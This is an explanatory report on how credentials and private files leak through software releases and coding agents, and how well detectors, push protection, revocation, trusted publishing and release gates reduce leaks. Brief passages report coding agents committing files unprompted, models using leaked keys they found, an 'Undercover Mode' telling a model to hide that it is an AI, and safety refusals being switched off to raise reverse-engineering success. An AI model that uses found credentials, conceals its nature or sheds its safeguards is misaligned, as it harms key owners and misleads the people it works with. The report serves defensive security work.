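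The usual defenses would have missed most of these images. Glow Labs found 93% of them in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where company scanners don't normally look, and scanners that read only text can't detect what an image shows.

#### Claude Code's permission file

Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again," it saves a rule in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a general pattern, but sometimes it is the exact command, including any password in it:

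```json
{ "permissions": { "allow": [
  "Bash(PGPASSWORD=hunter2 psql -h db.example.com)"
] } }
```

The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) summarizes a search of public GitHub by the software security company Apiiro. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, and 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret. These held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Older versions of the file held another 734 that were in no current copy. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, though one company it warned confirmed that its key had been live. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

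The file grows as the user approves more commands, and larger files are more likely to contain a secret. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 KB but in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code stored full commands like this by default.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. When Claude Code first creates the file, it adds the file to the user's global ignore list, which covers every project on that computer. But the list isn't copied to a colleague's machine with the project, and, like any ignore rule, it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

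It is less clear who committed the files. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, and Apiiro takes this as a sign that Claude often commits it unprompted. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) quotes Cherny as saying the cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in." The co-author label shows only that Claude took part in the commit, and a user may have told it to commit everything. Both accounts could be right for different repositories.

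Somebody had reported the fault to Anthropic in August 2025, more than a year earlier. The company's system automatically closed that report and later ones after 60 days without activity. After Apiiro's findings, Cherny said the team was looking into prevention and might build secret scanning into Claude Code.

#### Secrets in instructions

Agents also read instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session. *The New .env*, by the security vendor Radware, reports live keys in these files in public repositories. Radware repeatedly saw notes on fixing an "API key invalid" error that gave the placeholder key as the cause, and the obvious fix to write underneath is a real key. A note like that helps the next agent session but also exposes the key to anyone who reads the repository. Researchers have also caught models using leaked keys that the models came across.

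#### Configuration drift

A coding agent can also cause a leak by failing to update an ignore file. Xie argues that agents make configuration drift more likely because they write the file when asked but don't update it when the project starts producing new kinds of file.

People forget ignore files too, as Electron's stray log shows. Xie expects agents to do worse because users tell them what to build but seldom what to leave out, and because tests can pass when a program works, even if its package contains an unneeded file. This is plausible, but Xie doesn't measure how often it happens. The Claude Code leak is a weak example because nobody outside Anthropic knows who or what wrote the packaging rules, and Cherny blamed a manual step. Developers can also reduce the problem easily by instructing agents that can run commands to run `npm pack --dry-run` before each release.

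### How secret detectors work

Most detectors start with patterns. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, such as a known prefix followed by a set number of characters, so a short rule can find them. Ordinary passwords have no fixed format, so detectors look for context, such as the word `password` followed by an equals sign.

Many tools add a test of randomness, because machines generate most keys at random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits of information per character:

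H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The weak password `changeme` has eight characters, all different except for two e's, which gives 2.75 bits. A random key of 32 different characters gives 5 bits. A tool that flags everything above 3.5 bits finds the key and misses the password. It also flags most commit hashes and file checksums, which look random but are not secret, so a developer who pins an action to its commit hash, as advised, can set off the alarm.

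The most reliable test is live validation, which means trying a credential to see whether it works. The large scans used it for their strictest counts. A key that works is certainly real, but a failed attempt proves little if the tool doesn't know which server a password belongs to.

All these methods also work only if the tool looks in the right place. GitGuardian says 28% of the incidents it studied occurred only outside code repositories, in chat and other workplace tools. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar gap in skills, the packaged instructions that agents load for particular tasks. It reports that existing detectors don't check for credentials embedded in plain-language instructions, or for those printed by a program and then read into the model's working text.

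### How accurate they are

Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. To measure them, researchers need manually labeled data, such as *SecretBench* (2023), a set of 97,479 entries from 818 GitHub repositories.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine detectors on a labeled benchmark. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 6% of the secrets. Gitleaks, an open-source tool, had a precision of 46% and found about 85% of the secrets, a figure calculated here from its combined precision and recall score of 60%. TruffleHog found 31% or 52%, depending on how the researchers counted, with a precision of 6%. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%.

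When a detector has low precision, staff spend more time checking false alerts. Suppose a detector flags 60 real keys and each alert takes five minutes to check. The last row uses the sample from Kapelinski and colleagues' study of container images, in which three of 1,100 TruffleHog matches were plausible.

| Detector and material | Precision | Alerts | False alarms | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
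| GitHub's scanner, benchmark | 75% | 80 | 20 | 7 hours |
| Gitleaks, benchmark | 46% | 130 | 70 | 11 hours |
| TruffleHog, benchmark | 6% | 1,000 | 940 | 83 hours |
| TruffleHog, container images | 0.27% | 22,000 | 21,940 | 1,833 hours |

TruffleHog appears twice with very different results, partly because its precision depends on how rare real secrets are in the material scanned. A company that has cleaned up its code will therefore get a higher proportion of false alarms from the same tool. People stop reading alerts like these, and one person interviewed by Krause and colleagues said that most warnings were about strings that belonged in the code. Showing only the credentials that pass live validation removes nearly all the false alarms but misses everything the tool can't test.

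Detectors have improved since 2023, but newer results depend heavily on how the test is designed. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) used two sets of 400 artificial credentials. Gitleaks found 80% of one set and 90% of the other with no false alarms, and TruffleHog found 60% of each. Gitleaks missed keys because of the character right after them, rejecting half of 16 endings that are common in real code. TruffleHog found none of the Amazon cloud keys when they appeared alone, but all of them when the matching second half of the credential was nearby. The paper does not rank the tools.

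A machine-learning detector can also score misleadingly well when its test data contains near-copies of code it was trained on. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) calls for researchers to re-evaluate such detectors with this in mind.

Apiiro's permission files contain real leaks, so they are a useful check on all these percentages. Of the 1,379 secrets, 215 got past both Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so a company running both tools would have missed about 16%. TechSpot reports the share as nearly one in five of about 1,100, but 1,100 seems to be the number of files.

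### A test of a pre-release check

None of these detectors would have stopped the Claude Code leak, because a source map isn't a credential. Xie built VibeGuard to cover this gap. Just before publication, it checks for source maps, stray private files, weak packaging rules, secrets and risky dependencies. It then applies a policy to determine whether the release may go ahead. The default policy blocks any source map that contains the original source text, whatever else the tool finds.

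Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small purpose-built projects, seven with planted faults and one clean. One of the faulty projects imitated the Claude Code package, with a full source map and no `.npmignore`. VibeGuard detected all 17 planted faults and raised two false alarms (89% precision, 100% recall). It blocked the seven faulty projects and passed the clean one. It raised ten findings on the Claude Code imitation, and the two most serious were the embedded source text and the missing allowlist.

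Xie designed the tool, the fault categories and the projects, so the test mostly confirms that VibeGuard does what its author intended. The paper treats the recall as an upper bound. Even if the 17 faults had been a random sample of real ones, finding them all would be compatible with missing up to about 16% in practice. A bigger weakness is that only one project was clean, so the test shows almost nothing about how often VibeGuard would block a good release. Engineers tend to switch off a check that does so often. All three policies, from permissive to strict, gave the same verdict on every project, so the test can't help a company choose between them.

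The result for source maps is still fairly convincing, because the check only involves opening the file and looking for the source text. It doesn't depend on knowing which setting went wrong at Anthropic. But VibeGuard infers the package's contents from the project folder, so it could miss files that the release process adds later, as apparently happened at Electron. A check on the finished archive would cover those files.

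## Before and after: what changed when platforms introduced controls

A test on eight small projects can show that a check recognizes a source map, but not that leaks become rarer once companies adopt the check. Showing that requires counting leaks in a large body of real software before and after the control is introduced. GitHub offers the best case for this comparison because it switched on one control for every public repository at about the same time, and anyone can scan those repositories.

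### Push protection on GitHub

Push protection checks code before it becomes public. When a developer pushes commits (uploads them to GitHub), the server scans them for strings in the formats of known credentials. If it finds one, it refuses the push and shows the developer the type of secret, its location and how to remove it. The developer can remove the secret from the local history and push again, or bypass the block.

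GitHub (2022) first offered push protection to paying customers. A year later, GitHub made it free for all public repositories (*Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories*, 2023), though each owner still had to turn it on. On February 29, 2024, GitHub made it the default for public repositories. According to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), GitHub had detected more than a million secrets in public repositories in the previous eight weeks.

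The main independent measurement is Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, collected for training AI models. In July 2026 it tried each candidate credential on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Truffle Security dated each of these by the last change to the file that held it, and found that recognized types reached public code at roughly half the earlier rate. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) puts the drop at about 53% over the 12 months around the rollout.

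The dating method probably makes the control look weaker than it is, because a key that has been in a file since 2021 counts as a new leak if someone edits the file in 2025. Another bias could make the control look stronger. GitHub also reports many of the types of secret it blocks to their issuers. If issuers became quicker to cancel leaked keys in 2024, fewer keys from that year would have survived until the test, and revocation would explain part of the halving. The halving is easier to believe because Truffle Security sells a rival way of finding secrets and has no obvious reason to overstate how well GitHub's works.

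The same scan also found 199,843 working credentials in files last changed after the block became the default. Some developers will have bypassed it, but the larger reason is that GitHub blocks only formats precise enough to cause few false alarms. Of the working credentials, 51.8% were of types it lets through by default. These include private keys and database connection strings, which contain a server's address, a username and a password. Google's API keys are also let through, because pattern matching can't distinguish a Google Maps key, which is supposed to appear in a web page, from a Gemini key, which starts with the same characters but whose owner is billed for every use.

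GitHub's own figures fit this picture. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, reports that push protection stops about 30% of newly detected secrets of all types, and that GitHub finds the other 70% only after exposure. Truffle Security's numbers lead to a similar share. If about half of the credentials that get out are of recognized types, and the block stops slightly more of those than it lets through, then it stops about a third of everything developers try to push. (This is rough, because the 51.8% includes leaks from before 2024.)

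The list of blocked secret types keeps growing. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) lists several additions to the defaults, including tokens for the cloud company Cloudflare and one narrow kind of Google key. In October 2026 GitHub announced a small AI model that uses the code around a string to classify whether it is a password. GitHub forecast that this could more than double the number of secrets blocked. The model was still in private preview, and organizations on paid plans were due to get it first.

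GitHub's cleanup of its own code may be the closest comparison for a lab. GitHub found more than 20,000 secret alerts in its 15,000 repositories and cleared all of them in nine months. About 18,000 came from five repositories full of inactive keys, mostly test data, which left some 2,000 that needed attention. The company first turned on push protection everywhere and let no team opt out, so that the backlog could not grow while staff worked through it. OpenAI's partial rollout in spring 2026 shows why it matters that no team could opt out. GitHub's account covers the clearing of old secrets but gives no count of new ones before and after push protection.

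### Why a rising total can hide a working control

As push protection spread, the number of new secrets on public GitHub kept rising, from 11 million in 2021 to 29 million in 2025, according to GitGuardian. The total also depends on how much code people write, so the increase doesn't by itself show that blocking is ineffective.

The number of leaks is the number of pushes, times the share of pushes that contain a secret, times the share that get through. According to Pogorelec, the number of public pushes GitHub screened grew by a factor of 2.84 between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, and the number containing a recognized secret by a factor of 2.59. Suppose that a million pushes a quarter had contained 10,000 secrets before anyone blocked them, and apply that growth:

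| | Before blocking | Two years later, no blocking | Two years later, 30% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 1,000,000 | 2,840,000 | 2,840,000 |
| Pushes with a secret | 10,000 | 25,900 | 25,900 |
| Pushes that leak | 10,000 | 25,900 | 18,130 |
| Leaks per 1,000 pushes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |

In the last column the total is 81% higher than at the start, although the control has stopped 7,770 leaks and the rate has fallen by more than a third. Blocking would have to stop 61% of attempts just to keep the total level. (The starting numbers are invented, and in reality GitHub was already blocking by default at both dates.)

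GitHub found no detectable trend in the share of pushes with a secret over those nine quarters. That share appears to include pushes that GitHub blocked, so it mostly measures how careful developers are, which blocking pushes at the server wouldn't necessarily change.

A falling rate doesn't prove that a control worked. If coding agents make many small commits, secrets per commit will fall even if nobody becomes more careful. The trend in 2025 depended on the unit of measurement. GitGuardian's count fell slightly per commit but, according to GitGuardian, stayed about level per repository. Truffle Security found 11.09 working credentials per million files in 2023 and 11.62 in the first seven months of 2025.

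Leak counts also changed for reasons other than platform controls. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, so part of the increase it reported comes from better detection. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81%. GitHub's protection is weaker for newly popular providers because it needs time to add their key formats, and GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, that year. Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked 31 secrets per thousand commits in August 2025 and 13 in December, when the rate was about the same as for commits by people. GitGuardian links the fall to a new Anthropic model released in late September.

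A better test compares the secret types GitHub blocks with those it doesn't over the same months, because growth in code should raise both. Truffle Security's figures allow a crude version. If blocked types made up half of the 2023 density and then fell by 53%, unblocked types must have risen by about 60% to produce the 2025 figure. That rise is exaggerated because recent keys have had less time to expire. Still, the two groups seem to have moved in opposite directions, which a general change in habits or in the volume of code would not easily explain.

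### Automatic revocation by the issuer

GitHub also runs a partner program for leaked secrets. When its scanner finds a token in public code, GitHub sends the token to the company that issued it. GitHub says hundreds of issuers take part, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and OpenAI. Each issuer decides how to respond, and the program doesn't require it to cancel the token.

Truffle Security's test in July 2026 shows how much the issuer's decision matters, with counts that Linuxiac reports in full:

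| Credential | Found | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm tokens | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Hugging Face tokens | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub tokens | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL logins | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL connection strings | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

GitHub and npm can cancel a leaked token themselves. Companies run MySQL and PostgreSQL databases on their own servers, so no central issuer can cancel a leaked password, and it works until the owner changes it.

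Reporting does not explain the whole contrast. GitHub also deletes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, and npm canceled an entire class of old tokens in December 2025, so some of these tokens would have stopped working without anyone reporting them. The database figures may also overstate how many strings still work. The scan listed fewer than 13,000 PostgreSQL strings from 58 billion files, which suggests that it had already discarded strings pointing to servers that no longer answered. Even so, these corrections are unlikely to close a gap between 0.05% and 88%.

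AWS is a more telling comparison because it issues its keys centrally and chooses not to cancel leaked ones. For *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that its scanners had found in public since August 2022 and that had worked when first found. In August 2026, 88% still worked, and 768 gave full control of a company's cloud account. The keys came from container images, package registries and pipeline logs as well as code repositories, so AWS may never have received a report about some of them.

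When AWS learns of a leaked key, it notifies the owner and attaches a policy that blocks a list of expensive actions. The key keeps working, according to Convective's *5 Things AWS Key Quarantine Won't Do When Your Key Leaks*. The policy limits the bill if a thief tries to rent computers but does much less to stop one from reading files. AWS presumably doesn't cancel the key because that can stop a customer's service, a fear that also keeps owners from canceling keys. AWS also can't attach the policy to an account's root user, who has unlimited rights, and 526 of the 768 most powerful keys were root keys.

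When owners decide whether to revoke a secret, GitHub reports that revocation takes about 40 days on average and more than 90 days for roughly one secret in five. Those figures must leave out secrets that owners never revoke. GitGuardian retested keys from 2022 and found that most still worked years later, and including such keys would push the average far above 40 days.

Automatic revocation may still come too late. Truffle Security ran its tests almost a year after the snapshot closed, so they show that issuers canceled Hugging Face tokens but not how quickly. Before Together AI could act, an outsider copied the credential its agent had published. Partner programs also don't help a company that issues its own keys, as LiteLLM did with its master key.

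### Trusted publishing and the end of permanent tokens

Trusted publishing removes the long-lived registry token that a pipeline would otherwise store. It works in three steps:

1. The package's owner tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish it.
2. When that workflow runs, the pipeline service gives the job a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
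3. The registry checks the signature, compares the names with its record and returns a token for that package. On PyPI the token lasts 15 minutes.

Nobody can accidentally commit a token that is created only when a job runs. The job can still leak this short-lived token, as the GitLab pipelines did when they packed job tokens into public images, but anyone who finds it has only minutes to use it.

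PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025. PyPI kept stored tokens as an alternative, and in March 2026 attackers used a stolen one to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions. By contrast, in December 2025 npm canceled its "classic" tokens, many of which had no expiry date, and limited its remaining publishing tokens to 90 days.

The best evidence about these changes is that only one of more than 100,000 npm tokens worked, but this doesn't show which change was responsible. Automatic revocation could have disabled the others one by one, or the cancellation could have disabled them all at once. Either way, the issuer disabled them without the owners having to do anything. There is no comparable figure for trusted publishing, such as the number of hijacked packages per thousand projects before and after they adopted it. Other changes would make such a figure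 harder to interpret. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) presents a further set that GitHub, which owns npm, had made over the preceding few months.

The strongest objection comes from a maintainer of popular JavaScript packages who was a target of the same campaign as Axios. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), he points out that the attacker tricked the Axios maintainer into installing malware and then took over his logged-in browser sessions. He argues that trusted publishing would have authenticated the malicious release as genuine, because every computer involved would have identified the attacker as the maintainer.

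The hypothetical is plausible, and something close to it happened in October, when LiteLLM's pipeline signed and published an attacker's version. But it leaves out a benefit. If a project publishes only through its pipeline, an attacker with a stolen login has to change code or settings where colleagues can see them. LiteLLM's intruder left such traces, and a company can learn to watch for them more easily than it can keep every maintainer from being tricked. The newsletter proposes requiring a second person's approval for releases of the most popular packages, but as LiteLLM discovered, such a control fails if one account can switch it off.

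The case for trusted publishing is simpler when the concern is accidental disclosure, which the newsletter doesn't discuss. Trusted publishing removes one of the credentials most useful to attackers from the places where people accidentally expose them.

### Pinned versions and release-age delays

These controls limit the damage when somebody else's package turns hostile. A pinned build installs nothing new until someone updates the pin, whereas a release-age delay lets new versions through once they are old enough. In pnpm, an alternative to the npm command, a delay takes one line:

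```yaml
# pnpm-workspace.yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 1440   # minutes, so one day
```

According to *Adventures in Nodeland*, pnpm introduced the setting in version 10.16.0, and npm has supported one since 11.11.0.

The Shai-Hulud 2 attack showed how many credentials a poisoned package can reach. GitGuardian analyzed data the malware had collected from 6,943 computers, 59% of them pipeline machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. A live secret typically appeared in about eight places on the same machine, which helps explain why owners struggle to replace one completely.

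LiteLLM's March incident comes close to a controlled comparison for pinning. Customers who used its pinned container image avoided the malware that others could get from PyPI, and the two groups differed mainly in pinning. This is one case, but it happened in real use.

Many projects don't pin the versions of their build tools and libraries. Solarin and colleagues studied why rebuilt packages failed to match the published ones, and the most common cause, 47 of the 185 they identified, was a change in the version of a build tool or library. One Python package had been built with version 3.2.3 of a compiler, but the rebuild used 3.2.6 because the project didn't specify a version. The change wasn't malicious, but a build that accepts whatever is newest would also have accepted a malicious 3.2.6.

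The argument for delays is that known malicious versions were available only briefly. The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were up for a few hours at most, so a one-day delay would have blocked them all. Nobody seems to have compared companies that set a delay with those that didn't, and OpenAI's view that the setting would have protected its two infected devices is a judgment made in hindsight.

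The list of short-lived attacks is also biased, because it includes only attacks that were discovered quickly. In 2024, attackers hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, and an engineer noticed it about five weeks after the first malicious release. Waiting a day or a week to install new releases would not have stopped it. Somebody also has to inspect new versions while everyone else waits. If most attacks were discovered only because they harmed early users, a universal delay would just postpone the discovery. Automated scanners that open each new release can find an attack before it harms anyone, so the delay works best where the scanners are good.

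Delays also postpone urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions. Pins have a similar drawback, since a pinned library keeps its known flaws until someone updates it.

### Build tools that leave out source maps

No platform has made a change for source maps comparable to push protection, but build tools differ in their default settings. Vite and webpack, two widely used bundlers for websites, write no source maps in a production build unless an engineer asks for them. Next.js, a framework for web applications, also turns off the maps that browsers could download by default. Create React App, for years a standard way to start a website with the React library, writes source maps by default, as does Parcel, another bundler.

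Sites built with the second group of tools probably publish their source far more often, but no study appears to have measured this. The source maps that Swierzy, Ohm and Meier collected from popular websites could provide some of the data, because webpack usually puts its own name in the file paths in its maps. A researcher could sort the maps by tool and compare each tool's share of them with its share of all sites. The comparison could still mislead, because beginners may prefer certain tools and their code may matter less.

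Claude Code is awkward evidence for the value of defaults, because Bun also leaves source maps off by default. That setting protects people who never think about source maps, but not engineers who turn them on to get readable crash reports.

A company that uses source maps to track errors typically builds the program with them, uploads them to a private error-tracking service, deletes them from the output folder and publishes the rest. If the deletion fails or somebody skips it, customers receive the maps. Writing the maps to a folder that the packaging tool never reads removes this risk, because they stay out of the package even if somebody forgets a step.

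The other evidence on shipped files comes from single projects. Electron's allowlist cut two stray files from its package, and VibeGuard caught every fault its author had planted. Both results are better supported than any claim about bundler defaults, but neither shows how often such measures prevent leaks across many companies.

### Provenance and independent rebuilding

A provenance attestation is a signed statement that links an artifact to the repository, commit and workflow that produced it. A customer can check it before installing, and would notice if someone had uploaded a package from a laptop instead of the project's pipeline. Rebuilding is a stronger check because it doesn't require trusting the pipeline. An independent party fetches the source, builds the package again and compares the result with the published one.

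Solarin and colleagues tested both on 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries, using the newest version of each as of May 2026. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical byte for byte, if the files were identical but details such as timestamps differed, or if only parts that never run differed. Packages with provenance matched more often. On npm, 73.2% of their completed rebuilds matched, compared with 52.9% for packages without it.

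The researchers then rebuilt the packages that had provenance a second time, ignoring the provenance and guessing the source commit from version numbers and dates. Most before-and-after comparisons omit this kind of check. Using the provenance raised the share of packages verified by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it slightly on the Ruby registry. Even when the researchers ignored the provenance, the share verified was 24.5 points higher on npm and 39.9 points higher on PyPI for projects that had it than for those that didn't. Careful projects tend to both adopt provenance and have tidy builds. Any vendor's claim that companies using its product leak less has the same problem, because careful companies may be more likely to use the product.

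Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had attestations, depending on the registry, so few customers can insist on them. An attestation can also be wrong without any attack, because some release workflows change the source and commit the change before publishing, while the attestation records the earlier commit that started the workflow. The published package then contains slightly different code from the recorded commit.

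The malicious TanStack versions of May 2026 are the clearest evidence that provenance does not prove a package is safe. The attackers had taken over the project's own pipeline, so the attestations that named it were accurate.

Rebuilding could catch an attack like that if the malicious code was added during the build, but it would currently raise constant alarms. Of every 1,000 ordinary npm packages without provenance that Solarin and colleagues managed to rebuild, about 470 didn't match, and nearly all of those differences were presumably harmless. A sudden mismatch in a package whose earlier versions always matched would be a better warning.

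An outsider can't rebuild a closed-source program, but the lab can, because it has the source, the instructions and the exact versions of its tools. When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice under the same conditions, between 93% and 100% of the pairs were identical, depending on the registry. A lab that builds every release on two separate machines should therefore see few false alarms, and a stray log from one machine would stand out. The comparison would miss a source map if the project's settings include it in both builds.

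### Grading the controls

The table grades each control by the best evidence for it. "Shown to reduce harm" means somebody measured fewer working credentials or private files exposed in public where the control applied. "Shown to catch mistakes" means the control stopped real or planted faults in documented cases, but nobody measured its effect across many projects. No control meant to keep private files out of releases has the top grade, largely because nobody has counted those leaks.

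| Control | Private files in releases | Credentials | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push protection | Does not apply | Shown to reduce harm, for recognized types | Leaks of those types fell by about 53%, but 51.8% of working leaked credentials are of types it doesn't block by default |
| Cancellation by the issuer | Does not apply | Shown to reduce harm, where the issuer really cancels | 15 of 30,437 Hugging Face tokens still worked, against 88% of retested AWS keys |
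| Trusted publishing | Does not apply | Plausible but unmeasured | It leaves no long-lived token to lose, but doesn't stop an attacker who controls the pipeline |
| Pinned versions | Does not apply | Shown to catch mistakes | LiteLLM's pinned container image escaped the March malware |
| Release-age delay | Does not apply | Plausible but unmeasured | Recent malicious versions lasted hours, but XZ Utils went unnoticed for weeks |
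| Bundlers that omit source maps by default | Plausible but unmeasured | Does not apply | Claude Code leaked although Bun's default is off |
| Allowlist of files to publish | Shown to catch mistakes | Plausible but unmeasured | Electron's package lost two stray files |
| Automated check before publication | Shown to catch mistakes | Shown to catch mistakes | VibeGuard found all 17 planted faults in its author's own test |
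| Provenance attestation | Does not apply | Plausible but unmeasured | It exposes uploads that bypass the pipeline, but the malicious TanStack versions passed |
| Independent rebuilding | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured | About 47% of ordinary npm rebuilds don't match, though a lab rebuilding its own code should do much better |

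## Protecting agent code that customers download

A lab that sells a coding agent has to put a program on the customer's computer, and some customers will reverse-engineer it. Allowlists and pre-release checks reduce the chance of including a private file by accident. They don't help with private material that the lab includes on purpose, so the lab first has to decide what the program should contain.

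### What belongs in the client

Some of an agent's code can only run locally. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the customer's machine, so the tools that do this have to be installed there, along with the checks that ask for permission. InfoQ reports that the leaked source had about 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and a component of roughly 46,000 lines that handled requests to the model, caching and coordination. Anthropic could in principle run much of that coordination on its own servers, but it would then have to pay for the computing and hold more of its customers' data.

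A lab should never put its own credentials in the client, because anyone who downloads the program can get them. The customer should log in instead, and the lab's server should issue a token that gives access only to that customer's account. If the client needs an outside service, the lab's server can make the call with a key that stays on the server.

Unreleased features are harder to protect, because engineers want to develop them alongside everything else. Anthropic's source map exposed features that were missing from the public build, because its `sourcesContent` field contains the full text of each original file. A lab can prevent this by keeping unreleased work in separate files that the public build never fetches, so the map can't include them. Engineers then have to maintain public and internal versions of the code and keep merging them. A lab can also run the feature on a server,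 so that a leaked client would reveal that the feature exists but not how it works.

Rules that work only while they are secret should also stay on the server. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A permission check has to run on the customer's machine, but it can meet that standard if it still blocks dangerous commands after an attacker has read its code. Claude Code's fake tool definitions, meant to spoil the data of anyone recording its traffic, don't meet it. If Anthropic had sent these decoys from its servers and changed them often, a leaked client would have shown only that decoys existed.

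InfoQ also describes an "Undercover Mode" in the leaked code. When Claude Code contributed to public open-source projects, this mode instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI or mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or Anthropic's Slack channels. Anyone who can read such an instruction learns whatever it names. Customers presumably don't need a feature that protects Anthropic's codenames, so Anthropic could have left it out of their copies.

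The lab can also keep its system prompts, the standing instructions to the model, out of the downloaded files by adding them on the server after the customer's request arrives. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, so this only makes the prompts harder to obtain.

### What outsiders can rebuild from a finished program

Labs have always known that customers could read minified or compiled code. They relied on this being too tedious for most people, but by autumn 2026 AI agents could do much of the work.

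On October 15, 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its members rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs, a process called decompilation, which used to take a team years for a game of moderate size. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator said AI had broken the community side of the work, and that recent models were much better at using symbols and debugging information. A stray symbol file, like the one that helped a programmer reconstruct *Diablo* in 1,200 hours, is therefore useful to an agent too.

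Agents are well suited to decompiling games because a computer can check the result. The agent writes source code for one function, compiles it with the original compiler and compares the output with the original program, byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this clear pass or fail lets the agent keep trying for hours without supervision. It also cautions that many of the finished projects built on five or six years of volunteer work.

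Rebuilding a program with agents can still take a lot of work. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of running agents on a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of the rebuilt functions match the original exactly. At OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra price of $10 per million input tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost about $5 million. The real cost was probably far lower, because agents mostly reread text that providers bill at a discount.

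Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, measured more carefully how well agents can understand compiled programs. They wrote 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines, so that no model could have seen the code in training, and compiled them into 262 builds. Each build came with six tasks that tested whether an agent understood the program, for example by decoding files in a format unique to that program. The publicly sold version of GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks on 149 of the 181 builds where it gave a gradable result, averaging $13.50 and 18 minutes per build.

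Most of the missing 81 were refusals on safety grounds, which currently give software companies a little protection. With those safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a success rate of 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash gave a gradable result every time but fully solved only two of the 262.

The same study tested the usual defenses. Removing symbols lowered the four weakest models' scores by between 50% and 71% but did not lower Astra's. Tools built for the study to disguise and encrypt a program cut Claude Fable 5.1's score from 5.33 points out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's score fell by 0.10 points, and it spent about one and a half times as much money per point. Disguising a program still worked against models that were only months old, but a lab can't expect this protection to last.

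Claude Code is about 30 times larger than the average program in this test, and size remains an obstacle. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) examined 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the group, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too long when decompiled to fit in a model's context window of a million tokens. On two small challenges, three agents did about as well as the best human. The strong agents fetched new code from all over the program, while human analysts kept going back to code they had already read. Minified JavaScript is easier to read than machine code because it keeps the program's structure and text.

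Popular AI (2026) notes in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* that even a perfect reconstruction may never recover the programmers' original names, comments and intentions, and that systems that depend on a server remain much harder to rebuild. Source maps and internal builds give this information away. A lab should assume that competitors can work out how its shipped code behaves, and focus on keeping comments, unreleased work and server code out of the package.

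### A release gate, step by step

A release gate is a set of checks that a package has to pass before the pipeline will publish it. For a command-line tool on npm it could work like this:

1. **Build from a clean checkout.** A fresh machine fetches one named commit and builds the tool from it, so nothing left over from an engineer's debugging session can get in.
2. **Send debugging files to a private store.** The build writes source maps to a folder outside the package, and the pipeline uploads them to a server that only the lab's engineers can use.
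3. **Pack from an allowlist** that names individual files.
4. **Unpack the finished archive** into an empty folder, and run every later check on that copy.
5. **Scan the copy for secrets and source maps.** The scan should cover maps embedded in code files as well as files ending in `.map`. It can also search for codenames and internal server addresses, using a list that stays in the pipeline.
6. **Compare the file list and sizes** with an approved record of the previous release.
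7. **Stop on any difference that nobody has explained.** An engineer who expects a new file adds it to the approved record first, in a change that a colleague reviews.
8. **Publish the archive that passed.** The command `npm publish tool-1.4.0.tgz` uploads that exact file, whereas running `npm publish` in the project folder packs everything again and might pack something different.

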